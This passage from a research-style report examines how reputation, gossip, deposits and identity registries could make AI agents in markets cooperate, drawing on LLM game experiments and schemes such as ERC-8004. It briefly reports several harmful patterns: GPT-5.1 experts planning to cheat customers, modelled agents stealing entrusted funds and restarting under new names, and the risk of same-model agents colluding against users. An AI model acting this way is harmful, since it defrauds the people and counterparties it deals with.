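| Reputation, simple history | 32% | 41% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 77% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% |

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For example, it might cooperate only if all the players have delegated. A contract sets payments between players based on what each one does. In both cases the models proposed and voted on the terms. The deposit that a wary seller demands from the hotel is a simple contract. These results suggest that it would protect the seller better than a reputation would, but someone has to enforce it.

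Richer histories didn't help, although in theory they should have, because they show whether a partner had a good reason to defect. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompts presented it, did more harm than good, and that models may handle long histories badly. The evidence of harm comes mainly from the trust game, where the score fell from 67% to 43%, accounting for most of the drop. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also tried other history lengths and other chances of a further round, and the score averaged 44% across all five settings with either kind of history.

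The models also scored lower when another round was more likely, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. With simple histories, their score in the prisoner's dilemma was 54% when the chance of another round was 70%, but 32% when it was 90%.

When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. They rewarded cooperation much less reliably, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. If sellers behaved this way, the hotel's agent would do best to take a new name before every purchase. But the comparison is imperfect, because partners lacked a history only in the first round, when nobody had one. The models may have become more suspicious as the game went on. A partner who had just cooperated might also have defected in one of the two earlier rounds the models could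 see.

### Gossip

Reputation worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a donation game five times with each of eight models. Helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5, no two agents met twice, and only the recipient saw what the donor did. In the gossip version, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The researchers also added an agent that never helped anyone, to see how the others would treat it.

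| Model | Helped, no gossip | Helped, with gossip | Helped the agent that never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 6% |

The difference between the last two columns is an estimate of d. It ranges from 0.54 to 0.88, above one third for every model. Cooperation persisted even though agents sometimes praised donors who had refused to help.

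The result didn't always hold. In a second game, three of the four chat models (those that answer without a separate reasoning stage) helped the selfish agent at least as often as they helped the others, and DeepSeek's chat model helped it every time. When the agents knew that the donation game would end after a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, with or without gossip.

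Gossip probably isn't the only reason these agents cooperated more than those in *CoopEval*. Helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model. The prompts also explained how to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Without that explanation, o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model still cooperated fully, but Llama and Kimi cooperated less.

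Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0, much like the good and bad labels in the theory of indirect reciprocity. Cooperation fell sharply for most models when they weren't told what the digits meant. Even when told that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they did with gossip. Readers can also learn from a message criticising a donor what kind of behaviour to expect and punish, which they can't learn from a digit. A developer's average is also a number, so a seller's agent may need instructions on how to use it.

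### Choosing partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whom to deal with again. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o Mini, some prosocial and some self-interested, played three games five times each. Every agent wrote a short assessment of the agents it met, scored each from −1 to 1, and could pass on gossip. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

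| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own assessments, because they could return to partners who had treated them well and drop the others. Much of this is direct reciprocity, which the hotel's sellers can't use. They would have to rely on other sellers' reports, which puts them closer to the third row than to the second. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, but sellers most need to hear about bad behaviour.

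### Differences between models

An early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, found that some models sustain indirect reciprocity far better than others. Twelve agents running on the same model played a donation game for 12 rounds, and no two of them met twice. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Each donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and to whom. The donor also saw the same information about that earlier recipient, and so on, up to three steps back. After the 12 rounds, the six richest agents moved on to the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs per model.

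In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no clear trend. The researchers also checked whether generous agents were more likely to survive, which should happen only if other agents reward them. In each model's best run, survival increasingly favoured generous agents in six generations for Claude but only two for GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues object that self-interested players shouldn't cooperate at all in a game with a fixed end, but these agents didn't know when their game would end, so they couldn't plan to defect in the last round.

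A reputation can also affect models even when it isn't based on past acts. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models first read that a questionnaire had found the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The partner then played either a generous or an exploitative strategy and showed a face with a matching or conflicting expression.

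Three older models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, played 702 games each. GPT-4o's choices depended on the partner's stated reputation much more than the other two models' choices did. Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, then played 180 games each. They cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. The partner's actual strategy had a far larger effect, with the models cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

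By the standard above, a gap of 20 points is too small to sustain cooperation when b is three times c. But these figures cover all 20 rounds, and by the later rounds the models had plenty of direct experience to rely on. A seller that meets the hotel's agent only once has no such experience, so a stated reputation might affect it more.

In the last round, when partners could no longer retaliate, Claude always cooperated with generous partners and GPT-5.2 always defected against them, whatever their reputation. Only Gemini 3 took the reputation into account, always cooperating with partners described as cooperative but not always with those described as competitive.

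### Buyers who don't punish

Models may also fail to use evidence of cheating from their own interactions. In March 2026, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* described markets with four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each customer had a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cured only small problems. Experts could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, but a customer with a big problem would find out because the problem would remain.

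Each set of conditions had 15 markets of 16 rounds. In half the conditions, the experts kept the same labels throughout, so customers could remember who had cheated them. Experts told to maximise their own payoff still planned to cheat nearly all customers with big problems, and customers kept coming back once prices were low enough. With identifiable experts, the four customers earned a total of 55 per market, less than the 160 they earned with anonymous experts and the 102 they would have earned by staying away.

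Identification did help when the experts had no stated goal, raising customers' total earnings from 103 to 184. In an earlier experiment with people, identification reduced the share of big problems that experts left untreated from 73% to 64%. When the experts were self-interested, the AI customers looked mainly at prices, and their d seems to have been close to zero.

This was one model, and each customer had only its own memory, with no public record. But a public record would help only customers who were willing to act on it. Legal liability didn't depend on customers' judgment. When it forced experts to solve every problem, all the customers took part, even in markets that lasted a single round.

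Harrell and Traeger (2025) found that people's giving depended less on reputation in networks that included bots. If human sellers react the same way to AI buyers, d would be lower in mixed markets than experiments among people alone suggest.

### Cooperating with a likely copy

A developer's name may influence agents regardless of anyone's record, because two agents from the same developer may run on the same model, so each can expect the other to reason as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how models respond to this kind of similarity in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026). They told nine models that their partner in a single prisoner's dilemma was similar to them by some percentage, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

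Six of the models always defected when the stated similarity was 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The reasoning behind this cooperation can be put in the terms of the donation game. Suppose two agents decide at the same time whether to help each other, and both are inclined to help. One of them considers refusing. If it does, its partner will refuse too with probability s, because they think alike, and will otherwise go ahead and help. Refusing therefore earns (1 − s)b on average, while helping earns b − c, so helping is better when

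s > c/b.

This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition with similarity in place of visibility, but the mechanism is different. An agent's own choice is evidence of what its partner is choosing at that moment, so reputation isn't needed. The mechanism works even if nobody learns about a refusal and there is no later meeting.

Whether this is a good reason to cooperate is controversial. It is one under evidential decision theory, because an agent that helps can expect better results than one that refuses, but not under causal decision theory, because refusing does not change the partner's choice. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to reason causally, treating its partner as a separate decision-maker even at 100% similarity.

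Similarity wouldn't protect most of the hotel's sellers. A seller whose software runs on a different model has little similarity to the hotel's agent, and a human seller has even less. The seller also commits the goods before the hotel's agent decides whether to release them, so they don't choose simultaneously. Similarity might even leave outsiders worse off if agents from one developer cooperated with one another and exploited everyone else. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or third parties.

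The models also paid little attention to what the similarity score meant. Telling them which test it came from made little difference, even when the "test" was random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded the random scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Sellers' agents might trust a developer's name just as readily, whether or not it predicts anything.

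When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from models' real answers to moral questions, the models recovered 73% of the gains from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They rank this second among the mechanisms in *CoopEval*, just above mediation, but that ranking compares similarity's result in one game with the other mechanisms' averages over four. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, similarity ranks below contracts, mediation and repetition, but well above reputation. When they calculated similarity from answers to very hard exam questions, on which the models often disagreed, cooperation almost disappeared.

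A shared name may affect cooperation less than shared reasoning does. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected their partner to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the two ran on the same model.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed agents only the average record of a developer's agents. The questionnaire labels in de Melo and colleagues' study come close, but they described a single partner. An experiment on group reputation would have to measure how donors respond to an average and how agents behave when their own actions affect that average.

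To measure how agents respond to a developer's reputation, researchers could run a donation game in which a donor can give up 1 point to give the recipient 3. Agents would never meet twice, and the game would have no announced end. Donors would see only an invented name for the recipient's developer and how often that developer's agents had helped in their last 10,000 meetings. Some donors would see 80% and others 20%. Each donor's choice would count towards its own developer's average, so it could gain by helping.

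If donors respond in proportion to a developer's average helping rate, a developer that decides for all its agents gains by having them help only if each extra point in that average brings more than a third of a point of extra help. Donors would therefore have to help agents from the developer with the 80% average over 20 percentage points more often than agents from the one with the 20% average. With 400 independent decisions at each figure, the standard error of that difference would be at most about 3.5 points. The researchers should also vary the prompt's wording, because repeated answers to one prompt may depend more on that prompt than on the model.

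In the other half of the experiment, they could vary how many agents share an average, say 1, 2, 10 and 1,000, and who decides whether to help. In some runs each agent would choose for its own principal, and in others one agent would set the policy for the whole pool. If donors respond in exact proportion, self-interested agents that choose separately should help only in pools of one or two, while an agent that sets the policy should help in pools of every size. If agents choosing separately still helped in a pool of 1,000, there would have to be some reason other than the incentive to protect the average.

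Similarity is one such explanation, so the researchers should run every condition both with partners on the same model and with partners on different models. Using invented developer names would prevent the models' prior associations with real developers from affecting the results. The researchers could also show a control group random averages and tell it that they are random. If donors in that group still helped agents from the developer with the 80% average more, they would be responding to the number itself rather than to information about the agents.

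A final condition would show donors a developer average that conflicts with the agent's own record. If donors kept helping an agent with a record of cheating because its developer had a good reputation, publishing individual records would do little to deter cheating until someone changed how the donors' software makes decisions.

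## Can a record be attached to one AI agent and made to stick?

Even sellers who check every record can't punish an agent that has already changed its name. For a complaint to follow the hotel's agent, the agent needs an identifier, sellers need a way to link its acts to that identifier, and the hotel must lose something by replacing it. Current schemes have issued hundreds of thousands of identifiers, but few schemes reliably link acts to identifiers, and hardly any make owners lose much by abandoning one.

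### What counts as the same agent?

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) compares an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's history of incidents and maintenance. Each ID belongs to an "instance", meaning one user together with a history of interaction, such as a single chat session. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes linking each identifier to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and attaching a card that could list previous incidents. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), someone could also use such an ID to act against the one agent causing harm, much as an operating system can restrict a single process.

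An instance is a good unit for finding out who kept a seller's goods, but it is too small for deterrence. The hotel can get a new instance with a clean record by opening a new session, whereas replacing an aircraft would cost an airline far more.

Whether a record should carry over when an agent changes depends on what the record is for. If sellers want to predict what the agent will do, a new model or system prompt makes the old record a poor guide, as the differences between model versions show. If they want to deter the hotel, the old flags should still count after such a change, or the hotel could clear its record by installing an update. The flags should also still count after the agent's memory is wiped, since the hotel still remembers what it gained. But if a different firm takes over the agent, keeping the old flags would punish a firm that didn't earn them.

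One identifier can serve both purposes if it stays with the principal or deployer and the record includes each change of model or prompt. The sample name on the home page of Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* roughly follows this design, combining a web domain, which would normally outlast any one software version, with a version number.

### Public registries

The most widely used scheme so far is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and points to a file describing it. The Reputation Registry collects feedback from those who have dealt with the agent. The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work.

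In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
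| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, a hundred glowing reviews on Base cost 27 cents. The software bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second account. Bad reviews are just as easy to fake. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, and some reviewers had entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

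An earlier revision of the standard on Ethereum's website limited scores to between 0 and 100 and accepted feedback only from clients the agent had authorised in advance. The authorisation requirement would have stopped strangers from posting, but it would also have let the agent choose its reviewers. A careful seller would therefore have needed the hotel agent's signed authorisation before putting anything on hold.

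The link between acts and identifiers is the weakest part. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that more than 98% of feedback records on all three blockchains contain neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. A seller reading a complaint that lacks both can't tell whether the complainant ever dealt with the agent. An agent's record on one blockchain also may not follow it to another, because the registry doesn't verify the links that owners declare between their registrations.

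Registrations have multiplied since May. The data company ASPERN counts 941,317, of which 22% have a readable description, while the live counter in Lehmann's *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (2026) shows 1,172,447. Neither figure measures how much the agents are used. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined about 34,000 registered agents and found that 95% had no clients. Validation had no confirmed launch on the main networks when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data, and Lehmann's page still lists it as in development.

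### Signed requests and payments

Other proposals build on the internet's existing address system. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes several drafts before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Under one of them, Groundmark, an agent signs each request with a private key. The seller looks up the matching public key under the agent's domain name, and an identity service confirms who operates the agent and must disclose how it checked.

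Another draft, DNSid, is meant to keep the responsible party traceable even after the agent's keys or the domain's owner change. That would make it harder to shed a record by selling the domain. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, joined the project in July. All of this is at an early stage, and Agent Name Service also describes its specifications as drafts. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was still a recurring topic of debate when the IETF met in San Francisco in November.

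A signature would stop the hotel from denying that its agent asked for a hold, but the hotel could still use a different key next time.

Payments leave evidence too. With x402, a protocol launched in May 2025, software can pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request, and the buyer can attach proof of the payment to its feedback about the provider. But a payment comes from an account, and ASPERN could match only 1,080 of the 572,437 paying addresses it had seen, or 0.2%, to a known agent. Payment records also miss the conduct that the hotel's sellers complain about, because a hold that never becomes an order involves no payment.

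ERC-8183, another Ethereum proposal, uses an escrow. The client pays into an account that neither side controls, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client. The sellers could adapt this by having the hotel put up a deposit for each hold, which it would forfeit if the agent kept the goods too long. The sellers would then hardly need to know the agent's history.

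### Why cheap names hurt newcomers

Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators trust strangers, so a cheat can start again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyze what happens when players can freely take new names.

In the model, a large population plays prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the history of every name but can't tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

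If names are permanent, it is enough to defect against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If names are free, newcomers have to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. The veteran must do this with a probability of about

1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

With α = 0.1, that is 58%. Suppose a veteran cheats another veteran, which gains it 1, and then changes its name. It has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, where it will earn 1.11 less on average as a newcomer than as a veteran. The expected loss is also 1, so cheating no longer gains anything.

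Honest newcomers pay the same dues. Their losses are partly the veterans' gains, but average payoffs still fall from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1 and 0.89 when it is 0.2. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better. One could try distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated, for instance, but in a large population somebody slips up in almost every round.

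In the hotel's market, sellers should therefore demand a deposit from every agent without a record, including agents that would have behaved perfectly. This costs more the faster honest agents come and go. A firm that starts a new agent under a new name for every task would pay a deposit every time.

An alternative is to charge for names. The fee is a transfer, so in principle it wastes nothing, but a fee high enough to deter a hotel chain from changing names could keep a family guesthouse out. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do, so deterring them takes a fee a hundred times as high.

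### When a good name is worth burning

Even if sellers distrust new names, an agent can gain by taking one if its old name gives it access to enough money to steal. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as capital with two components, the agent's score and the amount of evidence behind it, both of which bring in business. In each round, the agent either works honestly, earning a fee and choosing how much effort to put into quality, or steals a share of what clients have entrusted to it.

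In the simplest version of the model, reputations change so slowly that they are practically fixed. The following example uses that version with baseline values from the simulations, scaled up to dollars. Clients entrust an established agent with $1,000 per round. The agent earns a 6% fee, or $60, but could run off with 70%, or $700. It would then spend $50 to start again under a new name, which clients would trust with only $10 per round.

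Honest work is worth 60/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, that is $600. Stealing once and working honestly under the new name is worth

700 − 50 + 0.9 × 0.60/(1 − 0.9) ≈ $655,

so the agent steals. The other rows in the table change one or two of the assumptions.

| Situation | Honest work | Stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | $600 | $655 |
| δ = 0.95 | $1,200 | $661 |
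| δ = 0.95, and clients trust a new name with $200 | $1,200 | $2,360 |
| δ = 0.9, and the agent must post a 10% deposit | $570 | $555 |

In the third row, the agent steals again under each new name, taking $140 every round and paying $50 for the next name. This pays better than honest work once clients trust a new name with more than about $113. That limit is lower when names cost less. Newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model have to accept poor treatment for the same reason.

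More business doesn't necessarily make an agent more honest. Without a deposit, the temptation to steal grows with the amount entrusted to the agent if

θ(1 − δ) > f,

where θ is the share it can take and f is its fee. With δ = 0.9 the left side is 7%, just above the 6% fee, so a better reputation makes this agent more dangerous. With δ = 0.95 it is 3.5%, and a better reputation makes the agent safer.

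The deposit in the last row is $100, which the agent forfeits if it steals. Locking the money up costs 3% of it per round, so honest work is worth less than in the first row. At 5%, honest work would be worth only $550 and the agent would steal, although a larger deposit would still stop it. Gatta and colleagues also find that honest agents put less effort into quality when their deposits are larger. They therefore recommend deposits just big enough to prevent theft, ideally in assets that earn interest or have few other uses.

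If agents post deposits, someone must decide when an agent has forfeited one. Friedman and Resnick thought that internet users would distrust a central authority with this power. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that an agent with little record in a particular kind of work post a larger deposit for it. In the paper's example, a record of 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate doesn't reduce what an agent must post for a security audit. The paper leaves open how new agents should get their first record, but suggests higher deposits, low-risk trial tasks or demonstrations.

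An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback stays with the token. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis, in which the prospect of selling a name gives its owner a reason to keep it clean until the end. But the buyer may plan to cheat. In the first row of the table, an honest operator would pay up to $600 for the established name and a thief up to $655, so the thief would outbid the honest operator. Sellers dealing with an agent should therefore treat a recently sold name much like a new one.

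This model is a better fit for an agent that handles clients' money than for the hotel's agent, which gains a little from each seller and never has the chance to steal $700. For the hotel, the cost of a new name matters more than the size of any single theft.

### Borrowing a developer's name

A large AI company can't drop its name and start again for $50. The problem is that other people can use its name.

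The crudest way is to forge it. An agent that merely states its developer's name in a request could state any name it liked, and the ERC-8004 registries don't prevent this. They can prove that a description belongs to a certain token, but not that the description is true. Suppose a fraction φ of the agents using a developer's name are impostors that always refuse to help, and sellers respond to the average of all of them. The real agents then bear only a fraction 1 − φ of the damage when one of them refuses. Leaving aside discounting, the developer has reason to keep its own agents cooperative only if

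1 − φ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the developer's incentive lasts until two thirds of the agents are fakes. Sellers would suffer much sooner, since even at 10% they would be helping impostors most of the time. Signed requests solve this problem as long as nobody steals the key, but only for agents that run on the developer's own servers.

Many AI agents send requests that don't identify the developer of their model. If a hotel rents its agent from a purchasing service, the service may send the requests from its own servers and sign them with its own key, even though the developer's model makes every decision. The seller then sees only the service's name, unless the developer confirms that the service uses its model. That confirmation still wouldn't reveal what instructions the service has added.

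When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nothing ties the name to the model any longer. Anyone can run a copy, retrain it to bargain more ruthlessly and keep its original name, or remove the name from a copy that behaves badly. The developer can't switch such copies off. A seller would do better to ignore the developer's name and ask who is running the agent.

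### Records that reveal less

A public record of the hotel's agent would also reveal the hotel's business. A competitor could use 5,000 holds and releases to work out what the hotel buys, when and from whom, and a supplier could see that the hotel was running short. Flanagan asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users. If the record is on a blockchain, nobody can delete the entries.

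Friedman and Resnick describe a way to make a name permanent without revealing whose it is. A registrar issues each participant just one name per market, using a method called a blind signature. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The hotel writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside.
2. The registrar checks the hotel's signature and confirms that the hotel hasn't had a name for this market before. It then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet.
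3. The hotel takes out the sheet and shows it to sellers as proof that the name is valid.

The registrar knows that the hotel has a name but not which one, though it could guess from the timing if the hotel doesn't wait a while before using the name. A cheat can't get a second name of this kind, so sellers can trust newcomers who have one, and cooperation in the model is again nearly complete. For AI agents, the registrar would have to issue names to principals or deployers rather than to agents, since a firm can create as many agents as it likes. It would also have to watch for firms that set up subsidiaries to get more names.

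Even a permanent pseudonym builds up a history, and a few purchases might be enough for a supplier to recognise the hotel behind it. A pass-or-fail credential would reveal less. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, players need to know only whether a recipient is good or bad, so a marketplace could keep the full record private and certify only that an agent has no unresolved complaints. The certificate should expire quickly, perhaps after a day, or an agent could keep showing it after receiving a complaint.

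ERC-8126, a related proposal on Ethereum's website, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Specialised firms would check an agent's code, website and wallet, and only the wallet's holder would see the detailed results, including a risk score from 0 to 100. But these checks concern technical security, so an agent could pass them all and still keep sellers' goods. Chishti and colleagues add that zero-knowledge proofs take extra computing power, and that protecting privacy with random noise makes records weaker evidence.

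The developer could issue the certificate itself if it has the logs. It would sign a statement that the agent's account is in good standing, and nobody else would need to see the logs. But sellers would have to trust the developer to monitor the account properly and to withhold the certificate from a paying customer whose account isn't in good standing.

The most private arrangement would keep the hotel's identity secret until a seller proves misconduct. An arbitrator would then either reveal it to other sellers or pay the victim from the hotel's deposit. This would rarely be necessary, since even a small chance of exposure is enough to deter an agent, or its principal, with a lot of future business at stake.

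Proof is the hard part. A seller can show that the agent asked for a hold and when it released the goods, if the agent signed both messages. The seller can't show when the agent decided to buy elsewhere, so it can't prove that the agent was holding the goods only as a fallback after that. Sellers could avoid this problem by asking for a different promise, for example that the agent will buy or release the goods within two hours. An arbitrator could check that with two timestamps, without learning anything else about the hotel's purchases.
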